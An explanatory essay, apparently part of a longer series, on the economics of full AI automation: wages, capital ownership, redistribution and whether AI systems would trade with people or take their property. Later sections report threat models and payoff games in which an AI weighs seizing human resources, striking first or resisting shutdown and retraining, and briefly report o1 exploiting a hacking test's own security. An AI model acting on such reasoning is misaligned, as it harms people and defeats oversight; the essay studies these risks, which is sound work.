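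Past spending doesn't settle the question. Teaching and nursing have grown enormously, but until now no machine could do those jobs, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from a preference for people. Imas and Trammell both cite research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of national income fell anyway because technological change kept creating more uses for capital. These findings fit Trammell's argument better, though they also fit Imas's more modest claim that labour's share can fall and remain substantial.

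They disagree more about labour's share of income than about wages. Trammell thinks wages may well rise after full automation, even as labour's share approaches zero.

### When the machine is better as well as cheaper

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is beyond the reach of machines. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew you perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would refuse better treatment for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. In his model, a machine can make up for that lack with enough extra compute. Wages for this kind of work would then still have a ceiling, but a higher one.

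People can keep preferring human workers even as the amount they will pay for them falls sharply. Suppose a client has time for one therapy session a week. A session with a human therapist is worth $150 to her, and a session with an AI is worth $60 and costs $5. The AI leaves her $55 better off, so the human can charge up to $95. If the AI improves until its session is worth $140 to her, the human can charge only $15, even though she would still choose the human if both cost the same. If her income then doubled and she valued both kinds of session twice as highly, the most the human could charge would rise to only $25.

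Once the AI's session is worth more than $155, she wouldn't see the human therapist even for free. Trammell makes the same argument about time in general. People who prefer a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even if it were free, and people who go to the theatre give up an evening they could spend on something more entertaining. This is a serious problem for people who sell services that take up the customer's time, as most care and teaching do.

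Studies that let people choose between human and AI providers have mixed results. In Imas's study, art buyers paid real money and valued the human-made print more. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) compared how 654 people rated creative writing with what they would pay for it, depending on whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. In their summary for general readers, they conclude that human authorship may matter less to people than people think.

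The largest study, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to interviews with human recruiters or AI voice agents. Those interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* reports that another group could choose between the two. Nearly four in five of them picked the AI, possibly for convenience, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, although applicants rated it much less natural to talk to.

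Applicants go to an interview to get a job rather than to have a conversation, so this result is weak evidence about therapy or childcare. Still, many people would have expected applicants to want a human interviewer. None of these studies tested a machine that was far better than people at something its customers cared about deeply.

### Buyers who don't care who does the work

Patel's main worry on the podcast was that only people prefer dealing with people. Machines that build factories for other machines have no use for a human barista. Imas agreed that he had no reason to expect an independent AI to share that preference.

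Some rich people may not spend much on human services either. Suppose two investors each own half of an economy's capital. One spends freely on tutors, chefs and live music, and her wealth grows by 2% a year. The other reinvests almost everything, and their wealth grows by 10% a year. After 50 years, the first investor owns about 2% of their combined wealth, so her tastes hardly affect what the economy produces. Today's investors have to hire people to build things, but with full automation they would not.

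Imas objected that people who accumulate fortunes usually want admiration and have tended to buy things or build libraries. Trammell and Patel replied that great fortunes broke up in the past because their owners died and left them to heirs or foundations that spent them. Longer lives or better-run trusts could change that. Imas had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions would be enough.

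### What it would take to support most people

If the economy grows enough, people can spend a small share of their income on human services and still keep wages at today's level. Suppose wages are 60% of income today and everyone who works now moves into these services. If output per person doubles, wages in these services must make up 30% of all income to keep the average wage the same. If output per person rises tenfold, 6% is enough, and if it rises a hundredfold, 0.6% is enough, which is roughly the share the American arts sector pays in wages now. Two economists discussing Restrepo's paper in the newsletter empiricrafting also conclude that this kind of work could let wages rise while labour's share of income collapses.

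But if half of that 6% went to a few famous performers, everyone else's average pay would be half as high. Imas says that workers need not be Picasso, only someone whose involvement makes a product feel made for the buyer. A good nursery teacher may manage that, but people who are shy, impatient or in poor health would find it harder. Customers' time is also limited. If everyone spent 30 hours a week giving one-to-one care, people would have to receive an average of 30 hours each. Most people would therefore have to make things or serve groups.

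Customers also need income from sources other than this work, such as shares or government payments. If people spend a fifth of their income on one another's services, each dollar of wages requires four dollars of this other income. Without it, they could still cut each other's hair, but they would have nothing to offer the owners of the machines that grow their food.

EIG's article proposes to provide the money through redistribution and to top up low pay with a wage subsidy. It argues that AI-driven growth would make this affordable and that the obstacle is political. The subsidy would raise the pay of a waiter or pianist whom somebody already wants to hire, but it could not help a worker whom nobody wants at any wage.

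## Could people live on what they own instead of what they earn?

When machines push wages down, people who own enough of them can gain more as owners than they lose as workers. In Hanson's 2001 model, people who kept a constant fraction of the capital would get rich even as their wages collapsed. But keeping a constant fraction means buying more capital every year, because the total keeps growing.

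### Two households over twenty years

Suppose machines are perfect substitutes for people, capital earns 15% a year no matter how much of it there is, and the wage stays at $50,000. On average, owners spend a third of their returns and reinvest the rest, so the capital stock grows by 10% a year. If wages start at 60% of total income, output more than triples in twenty years and labour's share falls to 18%.

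One household has only its wage. Another earns the same wage but starts with $200,000 in shares and, like other owners, reinvests two-thirds of the return.

| Year | Income without shares | Value of the other household's shares | Its income from wage and shares | What it can spend after reinvesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 | $50,000 | $519,000 | $128,000 | $76,000 |
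| 20 | $50,000 | $1,345,000 | $252,000 | $117,000 |

The shareholders' income triples even though their wage never rises. If they spent the whole return instead, their income would stay at $80,000 and their share of the country's capital would shrink by 85%.

The household without shares could also become an owner. If it saved $5,000 a year at the same return, it would have about $512,000 after twenty years, which would bring in $77,000 a year. Philip Trammell made a similar argument on Patel's podcast, saying that if capital is productive enough to replace most workers, returns should be high and even small savings would grow into large sums. But people whose wages barely cover food and rent couldn't save this way.

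Many people would start with very little. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that the wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. Among the poorer half, about half of wealth is in property, mostly homes, and a cheap house does not help run robots or data centres. Average human income could therefore rise sharply while most people lived much like the first household.

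### When lower wages cut saving

If workers do most of a country's saving, lower wages can also shrink the capital stock. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, study an economy where everyone lives for two periods. The young start with no skills or capital, save half their wage, and invest it in machines and training. In old age they live on the return and leave nothing to their children. Output is

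Q = 10 × (L + u × M)^0.6 × S^0.4

where L is unskilled labour, M is the number of machines, u is the productivity of each machine and S is skill. (The paper gives 0.5 for the exponents, but its results match 0.6 and 0.4.) Machines are perfect substitutes for the young, while making the skills of the old more valuable. The table shows what happens if u unexpectedly rises from 1 to 10. The consumption figures follow from the paper's results.

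| | Before | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.03 |
| Invested in machines and skills | 2.55 | 1.01 |
| Output | 18.11 | 22.66 |
| Consumption when young | 2.55 | 1.01 |
| Consumption when old | 13.0 | 20.6 |
| Lifetime wellbeing | 5.76 | 4.58 |

People who are already old when the machines improve do extremely well, because output nearly triples in that period. But young people's wages fall by half, so they save half as much. The next generation starts with fewer machines and less training, and earns even less.

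Later generations consume more over their lives than earlier ones did, but are much poorer when young. Their loss depends on the model's measure of wellbeing, which is the square root of the product of consumption when young and consumption when old. Sachs and Kotlikoff note that a loss is more likely the more weight people put on consumption when young.

A one-time tax on the old solves the problem. In the example, the government takes 0.25 of the 1.13 machines, keeps that number permanently, and pays the income to the young. The wellbeing of the old falls from 11.22 to 10.48, still far above its original level, and that of later generations reaches about 16. The young then have enough income to save, so the economy ends up with more machines than it started with.

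In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) reach a similar result with machines that run on software, and find that everyone can end up worse off in the long run. They warn that blunt remedies can backfire. For example, if the law required all code to be open source, firms would use free code instead of hiring programmers, which would lower wages, saving and eventually the capital stock.

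Benzell and colleagues describe this as smart machines undermining their own customer base. On Patel's podcast, Alex Imas objected to popular forecasts that automation would shrink the economy by leaving too few customers. For that to happen while technology was improving, he said, the owners of capital would have to stop wanting to spend more and stop investing. But in these models the damage comes from too little saving, which is a separate problem from a lack of customers.

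Whether saving would collapse depends on what owners do with their income. Sachs and Kotlikoff assume that the old spend everything, whereas the owners in the two-household economy reinvest two-thirds of their returns and need no savings from wages. The test in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) is whether saving out of the income from capital and machine workers can pay for the investment that continued growth requires. The richest owners today save a large part of their income, so capital would probably keep growing, but the danger to the young is that other people would own it.

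### When the winners could compensate the losers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) ask when the winners from automation could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If markets work well and redistribution costs nothing, the winners always could, because the economy produces more than before. If taxes and transfers waste too much output, compensation may be impossible, and workers then have good reason to oppose the technology.

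Markets that work badly can also leave everyone worse off. One interpretation of the Great Depression is that better farming methods made food so cheap that farmers went broke, couldn't borrow to move to the cities, and stopped buying what city workers made.

Much of the gain from machine workers is a windfall that governments could tax without discouraging production. When 300 machine workers join the 100 people in the bread economy, total human wages fall from 1,000 loaves a day to 500, while the oven owners' income rises from 1,000 to 2,000. If the government taxed half of this windfall and gave it to the workers, their income would return to 1,000 and the oven owners would still have 1,500. The ovens already exist, so taxing them does not reduce their number. But the government would have to distinguish old ovens from new ones, because taxing new ones would discourage people from building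 them.

The argument is stronger for land, because taxing land cannot reduce the amount of it. In the earlier example where labour and capital grow a hundredfold while land stays fixed, wages fall from 65 to 52 and rents rise from 5 to 397. A tax of just over 3% of rents would cover the lost wages.

Korinek and Stiglitz compare such transfers to insurance. People who did not yet know whether they would be workers or innovators would have wanted insurance against AI, but they could not have bought it because the idea of AI was not yet clear enough to write into a contract.

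### How large a transfer?

In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok estimates how much it would take to keep workers' total income from falling behind a path without AI. On that path, output per person grows by 2% a year and labour receives 60% of it. After ten years, the transfer needed as a share of GDP is

0.60 × (1.02 / (1 + g))^10 − s

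where g is the growth rate with AI and s is labour's share by then. If the result is negative, workers need no transfer.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Labour's share after ten years | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few tasks and adds little output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

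The small transfer in the last row depends on very fast growth. If labour's share fell to 22.9% but growth reached only 5%, the formula would give a transfer of 22% of GDP.

The estimate covers workers as a group, so some could still lose heavily. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) discusses an extreme scenario for 2030 by Anthropic's economists, in which restoring the pay of cognitive occupations would take about 9% of GDP. The economists say that compensation on this scale has no precedent. Tabarrok replies that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and that Britain once paid slaveowners roughly 5% of GDP. Both sums are well short of 9%, and the British payment was made only once. He also argues that many accountants will retire and that young people can train as nurses instead, which is more persuasive over ten years than over four.

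Governments could also find it harder to raise money for redistribution. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that rich countries rely mainly on taxing labour, so their revenue may shrink just as the need for redistribution is greatest. Alex Tabarrok suggests replacing taxes on wages with a tax on consumption. If labour receives 45% of income and does 45% of the spending, each dollar of tax shifted this way saves workers 55 cents. Federal payroll taxes raise about 6% of GDP, so replacing all of them would save workers about 3.3% of GDP, but it would not help people without a job.

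A basic income could reach those people, but its value depends on how fast it grows. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that the payment would have to rise with total capital income, and that owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. In the two-household economy, a $10,000 payment that grew as fast as capital income would be $67,000 after twenty years.

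Imas worries that people who depend on a government cheque are at the mercy of whoever holds power. Universal basic capital would instead give them shares, which they would own like any other shareholder. It is hard to know which shares to choose, because today's leading AI company could fail and an unknown robotics firm could take its place. Trammell suggests that governments could use a broad tax to buy shares and hand them out.

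*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes the purest version of this idea, in which each household receives a machine worker that exactly replaces its labour and leaves its finances unchanged. The paper uses this case as a benchmark, but assumes that people who are richer when the technology arrives will get more than their share of the machine workers.

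### Would inequality grow without limit?

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because as long as production requires workers, extra capital earns less and raises wages, which counteracts the growth in inequality. They expect full automation to end this effect. Unless governments tax capital heavily, nearly everything would then eventually belong to people who started out rich, saved the most and invested for the long run, or to their heirs.

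Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient for income in the United States is 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest the coefficient might settle at about 0.95 after full automation if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich save at a higher rate or earn a higher return, it keeps rising towards 1.

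They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment for workers who had little of it, and this works only while production needs workers.

These claims are about relative wealth. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that wages could be very high in such an economy. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a thousand times his current wealth even if someone else owned a galaxy, although he worries that great wealth turns into political power.

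In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to grow without limit, which happens only if its returns stay high enough forever. Rapid progress makes this harder because equipment that quickly becomes obsolete, like the computers in Hanson's model, must earn more each year to be worth buying.

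Albrecht expects a long period in which capital's share of income rises but labour still matters, and he argues that taxing capital during that period would hurt workers. Suppose the owners in the bread economy keep building ovens only while each one earns them at least 10 loaves a day after tax. With a 20% tax on income from ovens, each oven must earn 12.5 loaves before tax, so the number of ovens falls from 100 to 64 and the daily wage falls from 10 loaves to 8. The tax raises 160 loaves a day, but the 100 workers lose 200 in wages, so they are worse off even if they receive all the revenue.

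If machines are perfect substitutes for people, the same tax doesn't affect wages but slows growth, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. It would also be hard to enforce. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. That country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about ten years if the return is 5%, but in less than a year if it is 100%. Land can't be moved to another country, but natural resources account for about 5% of income, so taxing them could not stop the spiral.

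In another reply, the economist Tom Holden proposes taxing consumption instead. Trammell and Patel have since added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. It would guarantee everyone a minimum level of spending but still let ownership concentrate. The choice between the two taxes therefore depends on whether the aim is to spread consumption or control of capital.

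Trammell now worries less about one part of the argument, that ordinary savers cannot invest in private AI companies. He said on Patel's podcast in June 2026 that, excluding the smallest companies, private firms make up well under 20% of total market value, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon.

### If AI systems keep their own earnings

All these calculations assume that people own the machines. Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel never defend this assumption. He expects AI systems to end up with all the capital if the law lets them own any.

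Machines would not build up wealth from wages alone if their pay only just covered their running costs, because they would have nothing to save. In Korinek (2018), *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, AI systems can gain resources within the market by starting with an endowment, by being more productive or by being more patient. An AI system could be more patient than a person because it needs to spend nothing beyond its upkeep and does not have to plan for retirement or death. Some might spend freely, but those that reinvested would come to own the most.

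If r is the return on capital, and people and AI systems reinvest fractions p and m of it, the ratio of AI-owned to human-owned capital is multiplied every year by

(1 + m × r) / (1 + p × r)

Suppose AI systems begin with 1% of all capital and reinvest everything they earn, while people reinvest two-thirds.

| Years | AI-owned share if capital earns 15% | AI-owned share if capital earns 60% |
|---|---|---|
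| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 3% | 22% |
| 50 | 9% | 89% |
| 100 | 46% | over 99.9% |

People's capital still grows by 10% a year in the middle column and 40% in the last. Their shrinking share would do them little harm if factories made everything they wanted. It matters much more for land and energy, where richer buyers can outbid them for what they need.

Korinek and Stiglitz think people would be tempted to sell assets such as land. Suppose a hectare brings in $1,000 a year. A person who wants a 5% return would value it at $20,000, but a more patient AI system that accepts 2% would pay up to $50,000. Both gain from a sale at $35,000, but if the person spends the money, their children inherit neither the land nor the proceeds.

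Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest limiting people's right to sell land to AI systems and giving people permanent rights to use a certain amount of energy. Governments could instead pay people an income that rises with the prices of these resources.

A law could also forbid AI systems from owning anything, though Mowshowitz thinks they would then struggle to do business. Either kind of law would need somebody able to enforce it, as would people's ownership of shares. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people could control machines somewhat more intelligent than themselves, for example by threatening to switch them off. If the gap in intelligence became too wide, they think people could enforce their property rights no better than a two-year-old could against adults.

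## Would AI systems trade with people or take what they have?

Models of trade assume that each side's property is secure. If it isn't, the stronger side can gain far more by taking the other's property than by trading, even when trade would benefit both. In the earlier example of hamburgers and cat videos, trade saved the AI enough energy to make two more hamburgers, while taking the person's energy would have let it make 2,000.

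### When does taking pay?

An AI system that cares nothing about people gains by taking their property if

R − C > T

where R is the value to the AI of the resources people hold, C is the expected cost of conflict (including the chance of losing), and T is the value of continued trade with people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from almost the same condition.

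Suppose people's resources are worth 100 to the AI and trade with them is worth 20. If the AI would lose 50 in a conflict, taking the resources leaves it with 50, which is more than it gets from trade. If it would lose 90, taking them leaves it with only 10, so trade is better. The two options are equal when the loss is 80.

As AI systems become more capable, R rises because they find more valuable uses for land and energy. T may rise at first, while people do work that frees scarce compute, and then fall once another machine costs less than a person. C probably falls as AI systems get better at cyberattacks and weapons design and learn to run power stations without human help. But another effect could raise C. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, host Daniel Filan points out that the more valuable AI systems' possessions become, the more damage people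 could do to them, unless security improves as well.

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the answer could change.

| AI's ability compared with people's | Resources (R) | Cost of conflict (C) | Gain from taking | Gain from trade (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower at most work | 60 | 150 | −90 | 20 |
| Similar | 100 | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| Far higher | 200 | 50 | 150 | 5 |

### Fighting, threatening and bargaining

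Economists have studied this choice without any reference to AI. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Jack Hirshleifer modelled two sides that each divide their resources between producing and fighting. The first side's share of what they jointly produce is

F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

where F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts and m measures how decisive fighting is. If AI systems put four times as much effort into fighting as people do, they get 67% of output when m is 0.5, 80% when it is 1 and over 98% when it is 3.

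In Hirshleifer's paradox, the poorer side in a conflict often ends up with more than its resources would suggest. The poorer side gains more by fighting over the richer side's output than by adding to its own, so it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting. The effect disappears when fighting is decisive enough. People's prospects against much richer AI systems would therefore depend partly on whether the available weapons lead to total victory or to a destructive stalemate.

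Stergios Skaperdas reached a related result in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992). Two sides with no law to protect them may still put everything into production if fighting achieves little. When they do arm, the side whose resources contribute less to production tends to have more power, because it gives up less by arming. People whose work has lost its value may not get this advantage over an AI, however, because an AI that can copy workers can also copy soldiers, and the result has little bearing on two sides with very unequal ability to fight.

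A stronger side can also gain from the threat of war without starting one. In the worked example with a conflict cost of 50, the AI gets 50 from taking and 20 from trade. If people handed over resources worth 40 and went on trading, the AI would have 60 and people would keep 60. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives a similar example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that.

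*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives two standard reasons why AI and people might fight anyway. The first is poor information. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. The second is that neither side can make a binding promise. Suppose the AI accepts the payment of 40 and uses it to grow stronger, so that the cost of conflict falls from 50 to 10. Taking the remaining 60 would then net 50, still more than trade, so the AI has reason to make a second demand. People who foresee this may prefer to fight while they can still win, and an AI that expects them to do so has a reason to strike first.

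### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that trade would not protect people from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. His 2024 MIRI essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, disputes the claim that AI systems would leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so many resources.

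Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence that doesn't care about people wouldn't leave the Earth its sunlight, even though doing so would take very little of the Sun's energy. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he doesn't give that much to everyone who wants it.

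People might offer to pay a superintelligence for the Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth that much to Arnault, he wouldn't pay $77 if he could buy one for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage does not imply that people can produce more with the Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

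The usual arithmetic of comparative advantage also assumes that the workers continue to exist. Suppose a person does work worth $20 a day and lives off land and energy that would earn $100 a day if machines used them instead. Even if the person has a comparative advantage in that work, whoever controls the land and energy gains $80 a day by replacing the person with machines. Yudkowsky's historical examples are horses and Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

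He doesn't expect AI systems to be content with a small share of the sunlight either. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. His example of a persistent machine is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. In a hacking test, the program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a gap in the test's own security, started the program itself and had it print the answer. This is good evidence that training for hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence that an AI would want ever more resources for its own purposes.

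Yudkowsky's comparison sets C close to zero. That may be reasonable for a machine that can enclose the Sun, but it doesn't show what weaker AI systems would do before then. People also need so little sunlight that an AI with even a slight wish for them to survive would leave them enough, as Yudkowsky accepts. He calculates that 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would keep every human body running. He thinks nobody knows how to give an AI that wish. That problem concerns how AI systems learn their goals, and it can't be resolved with a model of trade.

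### Why people don't trade with ants

A common objection to the idea that AI would trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this comparison overlooks how useful ants could be to people. They could clean the insides of pipes, drive other insects off crops and check for leaks behind walls. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour. People could get almost none of these services by force, and all they could take from the ants is some dirt and a few crumbs.

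In her view, people don't hire ants because people can't explain the job to them or promise them a reward. Even a simple agreement, such as giving the ants a plate of honey in the garden if they leave the kitchen, would save people the trouble of killing them. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle would not arise.

In the trade-or-take condition, ants have a fairly large T and almost no R. People differ because they hold most of the world's land, energy and factories. Grace also concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI systems will at some point probably be able to do everything people do. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. They could still be paid to move out of the way, but they could sell the land they live on only once.

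*AGI and war* raises a similar objection against the economist Garett Jones, who had pointed out that powerful people and countries today usually trade with weaker ones. Most of the value of production now comes from people, so a war destroys much of what the winner hoped to gain. If 60 of the 100 units in the worked example depended on people's skills, a war that killed those people would leave only 40 to take. With a conflict cost of 50, the attacker would lose 10 units even if it won. Once machines can replace those skills, the attacker can take the full 100.

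### A game with contracts and a game without

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask whether the law could make trade more attractive than conflict. They define AGI more narrowly, as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They focus on systems with roughly human abilities and goals their makers did not intend. Such systems could do terrible damage in a conflict but could not be sure of winning.

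Under current law, such a system is somebody's property. Its owner can delete or retrain it, and the police would take the owner's side if it resisted. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game in which an "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
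| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. People face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, and both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Punishments don't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

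A right not to be deleted could bring peace, but only for some payoffs. In one version, people force the AI to work for them but treat it well enough that it prefers to obey. It gets 1,500 by obeying and would get 1,000 by rebelling, while people get 3,500. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone, so no transfer satisfies both sides. The AI would also doubt that people would keep honouring a right that requires them to give up so much.

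Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time of its own, and a court would enforce the deal. If each exchange gives each side 3 units, both sides gain 5,001 units after 1,667 exchanges, more than a successful attack would bring.

This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would only mean that more exchanges are needed, but no number is enough if the AI discounts later exchanges too steeply. If an AI values each exchange 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. The total can exceed 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. That limit is about 20% a year with daily exchanges and less than 1% a year with monthly ones. Larger exchanges, or ones that grow with the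 economy, would make the condition much easier to meet.

Peace would also still require trust, because if one side is going to attack, the other does better by attacking too. Suppose people will either attack at once or trade for good, and let V be the total value of trade to the AI. Trading is the AI's better choice only if the probability that people will trade is above

1,000 / (V − 4,000)

At 1,667 exchanges, V is 5,001 and the AI would have to be 99.9% sure that people intend to trade. At 2,000 exchanges, V is 6,000 and the AI would have to be only 50% sure. If V reaches 10,000, 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to trade.

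Research has found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. A review also found that about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. In most of these cases, each side had something the other wanted and neither could easily destroy the other, so the findings are a poor guide to trade with a far stronger partner.

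Salib and Goldstein accept that their solution fails if people have nothing left to sell. Like Noah Smith, they think comparative advantage could prevent this for a long time if AI systems are short of chips, but not if they are short of energy. AI systems that were short of energy would gain by seizing power stations.

They also accept that an AI could use its rights to grow rich enough to win a war with little loss. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, require them to disclose information to regulators, and deny them rights to privacy and unsupervised copying. People could also keep C high by preparing to cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems attacked, which would hurt AI systems much more than people.

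### Would AI systems need the law themselves?

Robin Hanson thinks the law could protect people even after their work has lost its value. He compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson puts more weight on that respect than on whether the robots share people's values. He expects the protection to be most reliable if robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. In the online discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett argues that war usually leaves rational parties worse off than trade does, provided they are well informed and able to negotiate.

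Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, has extended Hanson's idea. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of property. They could amend the constitution, and they would win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because every other owner would wonder who was next, and people would stop investing. In the interview with AXRP, he says that Russian industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks abolished most private property, though a civil war was also under way.

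If AI systems owned property under the same law as people, they could lose this kind of trust by robbing people. In the worked example, a direct conflict cost of 50 made taking worthwhile. If losing trust adds another 40, the total cost is 90 and the AI systems do better by trading. If people have nothing useful to sell, T is zero, and the loss of trust has to cost more than 50 to deter taking. Assadi's argument can therefore work when people live entirely on what they own, unlike Salib and Goldstein's.

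Filan objects that AI systems could distinguish between owners who produce something and owners who don't. A productive AI would then have nothing to fear from a rule that allowed theft only from unproductive owners. Assadi replies that newer models will make today's productive AI obsolete too, leaving it, like people, with savings but no useful work. Filan suggests that developers could keep upgrading AI systems, which would remove that fear. Assadi thinks people might receive upgrades as well, but he has no strong reason to expect that upgrading people would be as easy.

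The historical evidence for Assadi's argument is mixed. He notes that Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach respect each other's property despite an enormous difference in sophistication, and that the British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948. But he accepts that colonists in Tasmania took everything from people who shared no legal system with them. The seizure of Native American land is a bigger problem for his argument than he allows. He argues that breaking treaties with the Cherokee made other tribes less willing to negotiate and so prolonged expensive wars. Yet settlers kept trusting the deeds to their own farms, so a society can rob one group for generations while its members still trust that their own property is safe.

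His argument also requires AI systems to need protection from one another. He says it fails if one system becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, or if AI systems can coordinate so well that they don't need property rules. He gives a 5–10% chance to a rapid burst of self-improvement, which might produce a single dominant system. He also doubts that coordination could be perfect, because AI systems would still hide information from each other and struggle to prove that they will keep their promises.

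In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh ask what institutions markets would need if AI agents did much of the buying and selling. A human trader has a name, a reputation and assets that a court can seize, but an AI agent might sell a faulty component, move the money and reappear as a new copy. To trade with it safely, other agents would need a reliable way to identify it and somebody to hold responsible, for instance through a public register and a deposit to cover damages.

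AI agents would want these things for dealing with each other, which supports Hanson's view that they would need law, but they might not need human courts. A group of AI firms could run a private register and settle disputes in milliseconds, and people with no access to that system would gain nothing from its reliability. People's property would be safer if AI agents came to depend on institutions that also enforce human claims.

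### Losing ground without a fight

People could also lose land and influence while everyone obeys the law. *Seek Peace, Not Values* gives the example of houses with a sea view. If other families' descendants become much richer than yours, they can outbid yours for every house on the coast. If AI systems save more than people and come to own most of the wealth, they could likewise outbid people for the land and energy that people need to live. When a reader of LessWrong's *AI rights for human safety* asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything, the reply was that it depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing something.

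In a comment on the paper that prompted his remarks about war, Barnett objects to a definition of "disempowerment" that covers people who receive less than 1% of world income but live very well. It is fair to distinguish a small share of income from a low standard of living, but these people would still need somebody to enforce their claim to that share.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, each institution has less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system seeks power. The changes can reinforce each other. A company that replaces its staff with machine workers makes more money and may spend some of it lobbying for rules that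 favour automation. Governments that collect more of their revenue from such companies then have more reason to listen to them.

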